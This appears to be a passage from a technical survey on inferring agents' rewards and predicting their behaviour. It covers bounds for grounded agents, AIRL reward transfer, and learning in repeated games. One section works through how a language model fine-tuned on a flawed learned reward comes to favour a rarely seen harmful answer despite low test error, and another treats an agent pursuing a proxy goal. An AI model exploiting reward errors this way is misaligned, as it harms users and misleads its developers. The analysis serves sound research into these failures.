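| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
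| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the original outcomes exactly, so a system with either one is grounded. For patients on the drug, the system prescribes treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B.

Treatment 1 succeeds with Z = 1 in 40% of cases, and treatment 0 fails with Z = 1 in 20%. The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the theorem confirms that the observer cannot exclude either treatment from the data.

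The observer can't exclude either treatment because only 40% of patients already had Z = 1, even though treatment 1 always worked for these patients and treatment 0 worked only half the time. If the treatment doesn't affect Z, neither probability in the condition can exceed the share of patients with Z = 1, so no outcomes could exclude a treatment unless that share were above one half. If it were 70%, with the same success rates, the lower bound would be 0.7 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.05, and the observer could exclude treatment 0.

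Prediction is harder within a particular context. Suppose half of this 70% also belong to some context c, with the same success rates. After the intervention, all the patients whose outcomes are unknown might belong to c as well. The lower bound then drops from 0.05 to about −0.19, so the observer can no longer rule anything out.

### Weaker assumptions and additional knowledge

The bounds depend on strong assumptions, and Bellot and colleagues recalculate them for the same medical system under weaker ones.

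| What the observer can assume | Gap for treatment 1 over 0 is at least | Gap for treatment 0 over 1 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy for Y | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z = 1 becomes more common for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about Z changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

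The second row measures the error in the probabilities by total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Bellot and colleagues estimated these two values by random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Moving the full 0.1 in the most damaging way gives −0.6 and −0.9.

In the third row, the system has learned to pursue its own idea of a healthy patient, which agrees with Y in at least 90% of the cases where Y is 1. The observer may not know how the two are related in the new environment, and in that case the bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

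The fourth row describes a move to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1. If the observer knows this share and tells the system, the bound for one of the gaps improves on −1. The theorem behind this row does not always give the best possible bound. Without any such information, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

Agents may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If an agent chooses reliably only when one option is better by more than λ, the lower bound on the gap must exceed λ rather than zero. An agent with λ = 0.1 might therefore still choose treatment 0 in the example where 70% of patients have Z = 1.

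The agent is more predictable if it is grounded in several environments, because the observer can use whichever data give the tightest bound. Knowledge of the causal structure also helps. If the agent believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and outcome, it will expect patients on the drug to respond like those who already had Z = 1. It will then expect treatment 1 to work every time and treatment 0 half the time, and this gap of 0.5 lets the observer exclude treatment 0. This prediction depends on the agent's beliefs about hidden factors, which the observer cannot infer from the agent's past decisions.

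### What behaviour shows about perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its own decisions are fair or harmful. They define fairness and harm using counterfactuals, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

An agent considers a decision fair to a person if it believes the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. The *counterfactual fairness gap* is the average utility the agent thinks members of a group would have had if they belonged to the other group, minus their actual average utility. If the actual average is 0.7, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3, because the imagined average can be anything from 0 to 1. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes its decision is unfair. The range also always has a width of 1,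 so the observer can't conclude that the agent believes the decision is close to fair.

Behaviour reveals more about perceived harm, which is the share of cases in which the agent believes a default decision would have succeeded and the chosen one fails. In the original medical environment, treatment 0 fails in 60% of cases and treatment 1 succeeds in 60%. These groups must overlap in at least 20% of cases, so a grounded system must believe that choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. For the opposite choice, the range is 0 to 40%. (The theorem as printed uses the chosen decision's success rate where the paper's definition of harm requires its failure rate.)

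### Separating a reward function from its environment

In IRL, the observer usually doesn't know the reward function either. If it learns one with shaping terms attached to actions, that reward function may predict the wrong behaviour once those actions have different effects. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine try to learn a reward function without such terms. Their method, AIRL, repeats the following steps.

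1. The observer's current policy π acts in the environment, and the observer records what happens.
2. A *discriminator* learns to distinguish these records from the demonstrator's. It gives each transition a probability of coming from the demonstrator,

   D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) ),

   where f is a learned function.
3. The policy trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π(a | s). This makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

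Once the policy matches the demonstrator's, the best discriminator gives a probability of one half everywhere. Then exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

If f can be any function of states and actions, it is a poor reward function for a new environment. It corresponds to setting V to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, and rewards the agent for doing what the demonstrator would have done in the original environment. In a maze where the demonstrator went left around a wall, f rewards going left even after someone moves the wall.

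Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, and the observer keeps only g as its estimate of the reward. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward particular actions. Fu and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment where the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state plus a constant.

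### When the separation succeeds

This result requires a further condition on the environment. Let r be the true reward function and r′ another state-only reward function that explains the same behaviour. There must be some function f of the state (a different f from the discriminator's) such that

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[f(s′)] − f(s)

for every action. Since r and r′ don't depend on the action, neither can the expected value of f in the next state. In a deterministic environment, f must therefore be the same in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step.

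Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if the agent can reach both from some state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their *decomposability condition* requires all states to be linked. When this condition holds in a deterministic environment, f must be constant, so r′ differs from r only by a constant.

This argument does not hold for random transitions, although Fu and colleagues state the theorem without restricting it to deterministic environments. Suppose that in states A and B, both of the agent's actions lead to A or B with equal probability. The states are linked, but the agent's choices make no difference, so its behaviour is compatible with every state-only reward function. The observer needs a stronger condition: for every non-constant f, some state must have two actions that lead to different expected values of f.

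*f-IRL* (2020), another method for learning state-only rewards, relies on the same decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a different counterexample and propose a replacement condition. They require P − I to have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. But the environment with A and B satisfies this condition too. Averaging over the demonstrator's actions removes the differences between actions, which reveal the reward function. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that large random transition matrices satisfy the rank condition with high probability, but this does not make the condition sufficient.

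A second environment can help here too, but the earlier guarantees for two demonstrators with the same reward function assume that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the conditions for these guarantees are not enough if the observer has only demonstrations. Two environments can satisfy such a condition and still be almost identical, like the original switch and the one that fails 1% of the time. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns a transferable reward function from several demonstrators, with a guarantee for finite data.

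### How well AIRL transfers

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the reward function depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. When the reward function could also depend on the action, the resulting behaviour was only slightly better than random in the new environment.

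A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The observer learned a reward function from a normal Ant running forwards, then had to train a new policy for an Ant with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. Training on AIRL's state-only reward gave a score of 130.3, and the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. A policy copied from the normal Ant by another imitation method scored −58.8, so AIRL's reward function transferred much better than the copied policy. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, more than twice AIRL's score.

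Restricting the reward function to states can make imitation worse in the original environment. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward function could depend on actions, slightly more than the demonstrator's 1,811.2. The state-only version scored 891.9. On the normal Ant the difference was smaller, with 1,238.6 for the version that could use actions and 1,089.3 for the state-only version. In both tasks, an observer that selected its reward function by imitation score would therefore choose the version that depends on actions, even though it has no guarantee of transfer. A state-only reward function also cannot represent some real preferences, such as a wish to save effort.

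### Better imitation with a less transferable reward

Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared two reinforcement learning algorithms for training AIRL's policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from data its current policy has just collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses older data and adds an entropy bonus that encourages varied actions.

They first tested imitation on four simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah), with five training runs for each method. AIRL with SAC learned much faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the demonstrator's return. The SAC version also made several policy updates for each update of the discriminator, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the whole improvement.

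They then tested whether the learned reward functions worked in new environments:

| Where the observer learned the reward function | Where it trained a new policy |
|---|---|
| Maze with a passage on the right | Maze with a passage on the left |
| Maze with a passage on the right | More complicated maze |
| Maze with two barriers | More complicated maze |
| Normal Ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Normal Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

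For each pair of environments, Zhang and colleagues tried both PPO and SAC for learning the reward function and for training the new policy, again with five runs each. Learning the reward function with PPO and then training on it with SAC worked best overall, and did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Reward functions learned with SAC led to poor results whichever algorithm trained the new policy, even though SAC had imitated better. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already reported that AIRL with SAC imitated well but failed to transfer when the robot's body changed.

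The cause is less clear. Zhang and colleagues blame the entropy bonus. They derive an extra term in the reward function learned with SAC,

γα E[ ln π*(a′ | s′) ],

where α is the weight on entropy and π* is the demonstrator's policy. This term depends on how the demonstrator behaved in the original environment, so it can mislead an agent elsewhere. But the derivation assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone while the observer's algorithm also values entropy. If both valued entropy equally, the term would cancel. On this account, the trouble comes from a wrong behavioural model and not from good imitation as such.

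Zhang, Zhou and Zhou present the same transfer experiments with a different explanation. Older data come from older policies, and correcting for this with weights makes the updates noisier. But standard SAC does not use such weights, so this does not directly explain its results. An algorithm that reuses old data without an entropy bonus could help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its imitation results varied too much between runs for a useful comparison.

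### Demonstrations from a different environment

So far, the observer has learned in the demonstrator's environment and then moved to another. Sometimes it can act only in its own environment from the start, for example when it controls a different car from the one in the demonstrations. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much return the observer can lose as a result.

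Their observer uses maximum-causal-entropy IRL to find a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did. Let π₁ be the policy it would learn if the demonstrator acted optimally in the observer's own environment, and π₂ the policy it learns from a demonstrator who acted optimally elsewhere. If rewards depend only on the state and never exceed R_max in absolute size, the returns in the observer's environment satisfy

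| J(π₁) − J(π₂) | ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² · d(T_L, T_E).

T_L and T_E are the transition probabilities of the observer's and the demonstrator's environments. The distance d is the largest total difference between them for any state and action, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states.

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, an observer that matches the demonstrator's visits also matches its return. The difference between J(π₁) and J(π₂) is therefore the difference between the returns an optimal demonstrator can get in the two environments. For example, if a bridge is closed where the demonstrator drives but open where the observer drives, the observer may copy a detour it doesn't need.

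The bound is loose when the future matters a lot. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns can differ by at most 200, but the bound multiplies d by 9,900. It is therefore informative only if d is below about 0.02, which means the probability of any action can change by at most about one percentage point.

Slightly wrong transition probabilities can still ruin the estimated reward function, as Skalse and Abate show. Viano and colleagues bound the return of a policy that copies the demonstrator's visits, and their bound holds even if the reward function behind the policy is wrong. The bound also assumes that the observer can match those visits, and they give a condition for when this is possible.

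They also propose a method for handling the mismatch. The observer trains against an imaginary opponent that can interfere with a fixed share of its actions, and learns a policy that matches the demonstrator's visits even under the worst interference. In their experiments, the method performed more consistently than standard IRL when the two environments differed.

### Low test error and high regret

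A learned reward function can fail even if the environment stays the same, because training a new policy changes which situations arise. The reward function may be accurate on its test data but wrong about actions that the data rarely include, and the new policy may choose those actions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. They prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

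A choice between actions in a single state shows why both statements are true. Suppose the learned reward function has an average error of at most ε on the test data, and action a makes up a share D(a) of those data. The error for action a is then at most ε / D(a). If the rarest action makes up a share m of the data, no error exceeds ε/m, and an observer that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2ε/m compared with picking the best action.

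If m is 0.1, an average error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.02. But suppose a harmful action, with a true reward of 0, makes up only 0.0005 of the data. A learned reward function can give this action a reward of 1, be right about everything else, and have an average error of 0.0005. If the best action has a true reward of 0.9, the observer chooses the harmful one and loses 0.9. Limiting the loss to 0.02 with these data would require an average error of at most 0.000005.

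If the data include every action, some error level is low enough to be safe. But that level falls with the share of the rarest action, so no single level is safe for all data. A test score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the data cover the actions a new policy might choose. Coverage is especially poor for language models, which can give an enormous number of answers to any question.

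Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the new policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, often the model before this stage of training. The new policy maximises the learned reward R̂ minus λ times its KL divergence from π_ref. With a single question, the result is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( R̂(a) / λ ).

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with regularisation of this kind. Suppose a reference model gives a harmful answer, with a true reward of 0, once in a million times, and otherwise gives answers with a true reward of 0.6. The learned reward function is right about the ordinary answers but gives the harmful one a reward of 1, so its average error on the reference model's answers is one millionth. With λ = 0.02, the new policy gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time.

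A stronger penalty of λ = 0.1 would limit the harmful answer to about one in 18,000 answers. But if the learned reward for that answer were 3 instead of 1, the new policy would again choose it more than 99.9% of the time, and the average error would still be only three in a million. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also reduce how much training could improve the ordinary answers.

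## Predicting an opponent in repeated play

An observer that plays the same opponent many times can correct its agent model as it goes. But the opponent may be learning too, so its next move may depend partly on what the observer has done so far. Economists have found conditions under which two such learners come to predict each other, and others under which at least one never learns to predict the other.

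### Learning about a strategy

In a repeated game, a *strategy* gives the probability of each action after every possible *history*, the record of all earlier rounds. Showing Heads with probability 0.6 in every round is a strategy, and so is copying the other player's last move. Because a strategy covers every history, it includes how the player learns from earlier rounds.

A Bayesian observer infers an opponent's strategy the way Bayesian IRL infers a reward function. It starts with a prior over the strategies the opponent might be using, and after each round it reweights each strategy by how well it predicted the opponent's move. It then plays a best response to the newly weighted strategies.

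*Matching pennies* is the standard test case. Two players each show Heads or Tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher's prior puts weight 0.98 on an opponent that flips a fair coin every round, and 0.01 each on "always Heads" and "always Tails". If the opponent then shows Heads ten times in a row, the weight on "always Heads" rises to 0.91, and the matcher expects Heads next with 96% probability.

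### When the forecasts become accurate

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which a Bayesian observer learns to predict play. Given its own strategy and its prior, the observer must assign positive probability to every set of infinite sequences of play that has positive probability under the two players' actual strategies. This condition is called *absolute continuity*. When it holds, the observer's forecasts of future play approach the true probabilities. If both players meet the condition and play best responses, their play comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

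The easiest way to meet the condition is to have a *grain of truth*, which means that the prior gives some positive weight α to the opponent's actual strategy. The weight can be tiny. For any history h, the observer then expects h with a probability of at least α · μ(h), so the ratio μ(h) / μ̃(h) can never exceed 1/α. Each round multiplies this ratio by

(true probability of the opponent's move) / (forecast probability of the opponent's move).

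Under μ̃ the ratio behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, with an expected value that never changes. Since it also cannot go below zero, it almost surely converges to a limit. If the forecasts kept differing from the truth by some fixed amount, the ratio would keep changing, so the forecasts must approach the truth. The argument goes back to Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem on the merging of opinions.

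The same inequality limits the forecasts' expected excess log loss, summed over all rounds of the infinite game, to ln(1/α), which is 6.9 nats when α = 0.001. If there are two actions, Pinsker's inequality then implies that there are at most 345 rounds, in expectation, in which the forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more, although those rounds may come late.

Absolute continuity can fail even if the observer never sees anything it thought impossible. Suppose the matcher has the three-strategy prior and the opponent alternates between Heads and Tails. After two rounds, the matcher has ruled out every strategy except coin-flipping. It then gives Heads a 50% probability in every later round, although the alternating pattern determines each move.

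The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the opponent shows Heads with probability 0.6 every round, and the observer's prior is uniform over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The share of Heads tends to exactly 0.6 with probability 1, but the observer gives this event probability zero. The observer's forecast for the next round still approaches 0.6.

Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee covers only the sequence of moves the players make, so the observer may stay wrong about how the opponent would answer other moves. The guarantee also depends on the prior, because no forecasting method works against every opponent. For any method, there is an opponent that shows Tails whenever the method gives Heads a probability above one half, and Heads otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

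### Why an open-minded prior conflicts with playing well

Every prior must therefore leave some strategies out. Giving weight to every strategy up to some level of complexity does not always ensure that only strange ones are left out. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many games, when both players do this, their best responses fall outside the range of strategies they considered.

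In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) restates the result as a conflict between three conditions. Each player has a set of strategies, which we can think of as the ones the other player considers possible.

- *Learnability.* If both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to predict the other.
- *Consistency.* Each player has a best response in its own set.
- *Diversity.* If a set contains a strategy, the other player's set contains simple variants of it, such as one that follows the same rule but swaps Heads and Tails. Also, for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a *pure* strategy, one that never randomises, which always picks an action the randomising strategy could have picked.

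If all three held, both players could choose strategies from their sets and would learn to predict each other. Matching pennies shows why they cannot all hold.

1. Take any pure strategy s in the matcher's set. By diversity, the other player's set contains a strategy that always shows the opposite of what s is about to show. It can do this because s depends only on the history, which both players can see.
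2. By learnability, a matcher that used s against this opponent would come to expect a loss in every round. Flipping a coin would at least break even, so s is not a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
3. A randomising strategy is a best response only if all the pure strategies it might end up following are best responses as well. By diversity, the set contains one of these, and step 2 has already excluded it.
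4. The matcher therefore has no best response in its own set.

Nachbar calls the opposing strategy in step 1 an *evil twin*. The theorem holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither has a *weakly dominant* action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. It also holds for players of any patience if each can guarantee itself a higher payoff by randomising than by sticking to one action.

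Play can go wrong under the three-strategy prior, in which each player gives some weight to coin-flipping, "always Heads" and "always Tails". One best response for the matcher is to copy the opponent's first move in every later round, and one for the opponent is to show the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round. If both start with Heads, the matcher wins the first round. From then on, the matcher shows Heads and the opponent shows Tails, so the matcher loses every round. Once the matcher has seen both Heads and Tails, coin-flipping is the only strategy in its prior that fits. It therefore forecasts a 50% chance of Heads each time, expects to break even, and sees no reason to change. Over 100 rounds, it wins one and loses 99.

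Adding more strategies to the prior does not remove the conflict. There are countably many computer programs, so a prior can give some weight to every strategy a program could follow, and an observer with that prior would learn to predict any of them. But Nachbar shows that no program is even approximately a best response to such a prior, and that no program can compute it, so a player that is itself a program must leave out some of the programs it might face.

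### Which of Nachbar's conditions to give up

In the 2003 version, the conflict remains even if each player only needs to come within a small amount of the best response in every situation it considers possible. The conflict does not arise in some games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma with impatient players, who always defect whatever they believe.

Giving up diversity makes correct forecasts possible. For example, if each player in matching pennies is certain that the other flips a coin, then flipping a coin is a best response and both forecasts are right. But the players then start at an equilibrium, and learning was supposed to explain how they reach one.

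Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the learnability requirement instead. He requires only optimal play to be learnable, rather than every strategy in the set, because Kalai and Lehrer's result needs players to predict only the play that actually occurs. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including *coordination games*, where players gain by making matching choices.

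Nachbar's theorem shows that being open-minded is not enough to guarantee successful prediction. He does not claim that prediction must fail, or even that failure is likely.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a stronger failure for a narrower class of games. They put no restriction on the players' priors, their patience or the way they learn. Their premises are:

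- The players are exactly rational, so they never choose an action that they expect to be even slightly worse than another.
- Each player's payoffs include small private amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution before the game begins.
- The players learn about each other only from the actions they see.
- Without the private amounts, the game is zero-sum and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions, as in matching pennies.

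If the private amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other. Learning to predict means that the average squared error of the player's forecasts shrinks to zero.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. In Foster and Young's example, the players compete for treats such as an ice-cream cone or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each one. Suppose the mismatching player values a win with Heads at 1.04 and a win with Tails at 1. One action is then strictly better for this player unless it expects the matcher to show Heads with probability exactly 2.04/4.04 (about 50.5%), in which case it is indifferent between the two.

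After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and the player's learning rule gives one forecast for each. Even over an infinite game, the possible forecasts form a countable list. The list doesn't depend on the player's own private amounts, because those amounts carry no information about its opponent. Since the amounts are drawn from a continuous distribution, there is zero probability that they make the player exactly indifferent at any forecast on the list.

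Both players therefore choose Heads or Tails with certainty in every round, and one of them loses. The loser must have given a probability of about one half or more to the side the winner did not show, so in every round one player's forecast is wrong by about one half or more.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might coordinate through threats and promises without randomising. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with this case. They show that accurate forecasts would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

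The most obvious premise to drop is exact rationality. A player that accepts a loss of 0.01 can still flip a coin when its forecast is 50.5% instead of exactly 50%. Foster and Young study such players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy, tests it against recent play and replaces it if it fails the test. The player's own strategy only has to be close to a best response to that hypothesis.

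Another objection concerns the standard of accuracy. Foster and Young compare each forecast with what the particular opponent is about to do, which Nachbar argues can be too much to ask when payoffs are private. If half of all possible opponents would show Heads after the current history, an observer that cannot tell them apart can do no better than forecast 50%, but that forecast is still wrong by one half about the opponent the observer actually faces.

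Averages over many rounds can also hide the failure. If both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, the long-run shares of Heads and Tails converge to the equilibrium. Each player comes to forecast a 50% chance of Heads, which looks accurate when checked against the totals, even though the opponent's next move is usually certain.

### Priors that contain the players themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply if each player's prior gave some weight to the other's best response. Constructing such priors is called the *grain of truth problem*, and it is hard because it is circular. The observer's best response depends on its prior over the opponent's strategies, which has to include the opponent's best response. That response depends on the opponent's prior over the observer's strategies, which has to include the observer's best response.

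*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) resolves the circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does program P output 1 with a probability above p?", where P may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

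The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, a case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Two players in matching pennies who ask the oracle which action is better randomise for the same reason, although neither is trying to be unpredictable.

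Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. A prior can give weight to all of these strategies, and the best response to that prior is also one of them. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies when the repeated game is known, and play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Nachbar's theorem implies that this class must violate one of his conditions in matching pennies. The class contains the simple variants, because a program can swap Heads and Tails with one more line of code. So it must lack a pure version of the best response. When two actions are exactly tied, the player relies on the oracle's random answer, and no program in the class can replace every such answer with a fixed choice.

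Foster and Young's result still holds, but for a different reason. The construction covers only players whose payoffs a program can compute. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution, as in their result, has zero probability of being one of them.

If the players don't know the game, a Bayesian best response is no longer enough, because a player may stop exploring too early and never discover a better action. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein instead use *Thompson sampling*, in which the player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. These players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike points out that two such players in a repeated prisoner's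 dilemma may defect forever, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

No computer can run a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to every game whose rules a program can compute, using strategies that are *limit-computable*. A program can approximate such a strategy with a series of guesses that converge to the right answer, but in general nobody can tell how close the latest guess is, so a player with a deadline gets no guarantee. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe their solution as purely theoretical, though they expect the computable approximations to suggest practical methods.

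### Predicting every move and still losing

The observer needs no oracle if it can list a finite number of hypotheses, one of which is true. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) study an observer that sees its opponent's moves but not who wins. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, and every action beats at least one other action and loses to at least one. The opponent knows the payoffs and follows a fixed rule that the observer also knows, such as always playing a best response to the observer's last move. The observer does not know the payoffs or the fixed order in which the opponent breaks ties.

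A hypothesis is a table of payoffs and an order for breaking ties. In each round, the observer predicts the move that most of the remaining hypotheses predict, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so with N hypotheses the observer makes at most log₂ N mistakes. A game with six actions has 15 pairs of different actions, each with three possible results, and 720 possible tie-breaking orders. That makes about 10 billion hypotheses but at most 33 mistakes. The method takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to check every remaining hypothesis in every round.

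Correct predictions still do not tell the observer how to win. Blum and Dutz construct two payoff tables for a game with two sets of rock, paper and scissors. Within each set, the usual rules apply, but the tables disagree about some contests between a move from the first set and one from the second. Suppose the observer adopts the wrong table, and its opponent plays a best response to the observer's last move. Play then repeats these three rounds:

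| Opponent's move | Observer's reply | Payoff the observer expects | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Second scissors | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | Second paper | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | Second rock | 1 | −1 |

The observer predicts every move correctly. In both tables, scissors beats second scissors, paper beats second paper and rock beats second rock, so the opponent's moves fit either one. Over 300 rounds, the observer expects 300 wins but gets 100 ties and 200 losses, and it never sees evidence against its table. It could have won every round by replying with paper, rock and scissors from the first set, but in the wrong table these replies score the same as the ones it chose, so it had no reason to prefer them.

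The remedy is for the observer to choose moves that reveal how the opponent responds. The observer plays each of the six actions once and records what the opponent does next. Because this opponent always plays a best response to the last move, each recorded response beats the action the observer had just played. After seven rounds, the observer knows a winning reply to every action. It can also predict the opponent's next move, since the opponent always responds to the same move in the same way. The observer therefore wins every round from the eighth onwards without having seen any payoffs.

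Other biases take longer to exploit. If an opponent treats the observer's least-used action as overdue and responds to it, the observer can win every round from the eighteenth onward. Some opponents choose the action that would have scored best against everything the observer has played. The observer then has to repeat each new action until it outweighs all the earlier ones, which takes 365 rounds when there are six actions.

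The method works only if the opponent's choices depend on the payoffs in a way that the observer understands. An opponent that always plays the same action is easy to predict, but the observer cannot learn from its moves which action beats it. Knowing that the opponent follows one of several rules may not be enough either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always picks the best reply to the last move behaves exactly like one that picks the worst reply in a reversed game, where rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Any move that wins under one hypothesis loses under the other, so the observer cannot guarantee an average payoff above zero. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation of Alice, in which she pursues the opposite of what she wants, has the same structure. In this game, the observer could tell the two hypotheses apart by seeing the payoff from a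 single round that was not a tie.

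## What play never reveals about an opponent

Even when Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees accurate forecasts of play, the observer may stay wrong about how its opponent would respond to moves the observer never makes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes how such errors can last forever. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct in every situation that play reaches but may be wrong elsewhere. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each strategy must be a best response to what the other players would really do.

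### A cooperator that nobody tests

In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9.

The observer gives a probability of 0.6 to an opponent that cooperates until betrayed and then defects for ever, and 0.4 to one that always cooperates. Its possible returns are:

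| Observer's plan | Opponent cooperates until betrayed | Opponent always cooperates | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 50 = 28.4 |

More complicated plans do no better. Once the observer has defected, it should keep defecting against either opponent, and it learns nothing by waiting before its first defection. It therefore cooperates forever.

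Both hypotheses predict that the opponent will cooperate in every round, and it does. The observer's forecasts are perfect from the start, and its probabilities for the two hypotheses stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however long the game lasts. If the opponent would always cooperate, the observer forgoes a return of 20. The opponent's behaviour also makes sense if it wrongly believes that the observer would punish a defection.

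The observer would defect if it gave "always cooperates" a probability above 4/9. An observer that starts at 0.45 defects at once and learns the truth in the next round, while one that starts at 0.44 never learns it.

### Which mistakes correct themselves

The opposite mistake would not last. If the observer wrongly believed that defecting was safe, it would defect and see the opponent retaliate. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) distinguishes false beliefs that lead to a test from those that prevent one.

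In one of their examples, an international agency sets policy for two countries that compete for foreign investment. Both grant monopolies to foreign investors, and the investment in each country is worth a total of 3 to the country and the investor. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the agency's records, therefore, a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both countries refused, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and the total would rise to 4 per country. The agency can't learn this from its records because the two countries have never refused at the same time.

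Players can escape such an equilibrium by experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine report that sufficiently patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about the immediate response to a deviation, but beliefs about what would happen two or more steps off the path can remain wrong.

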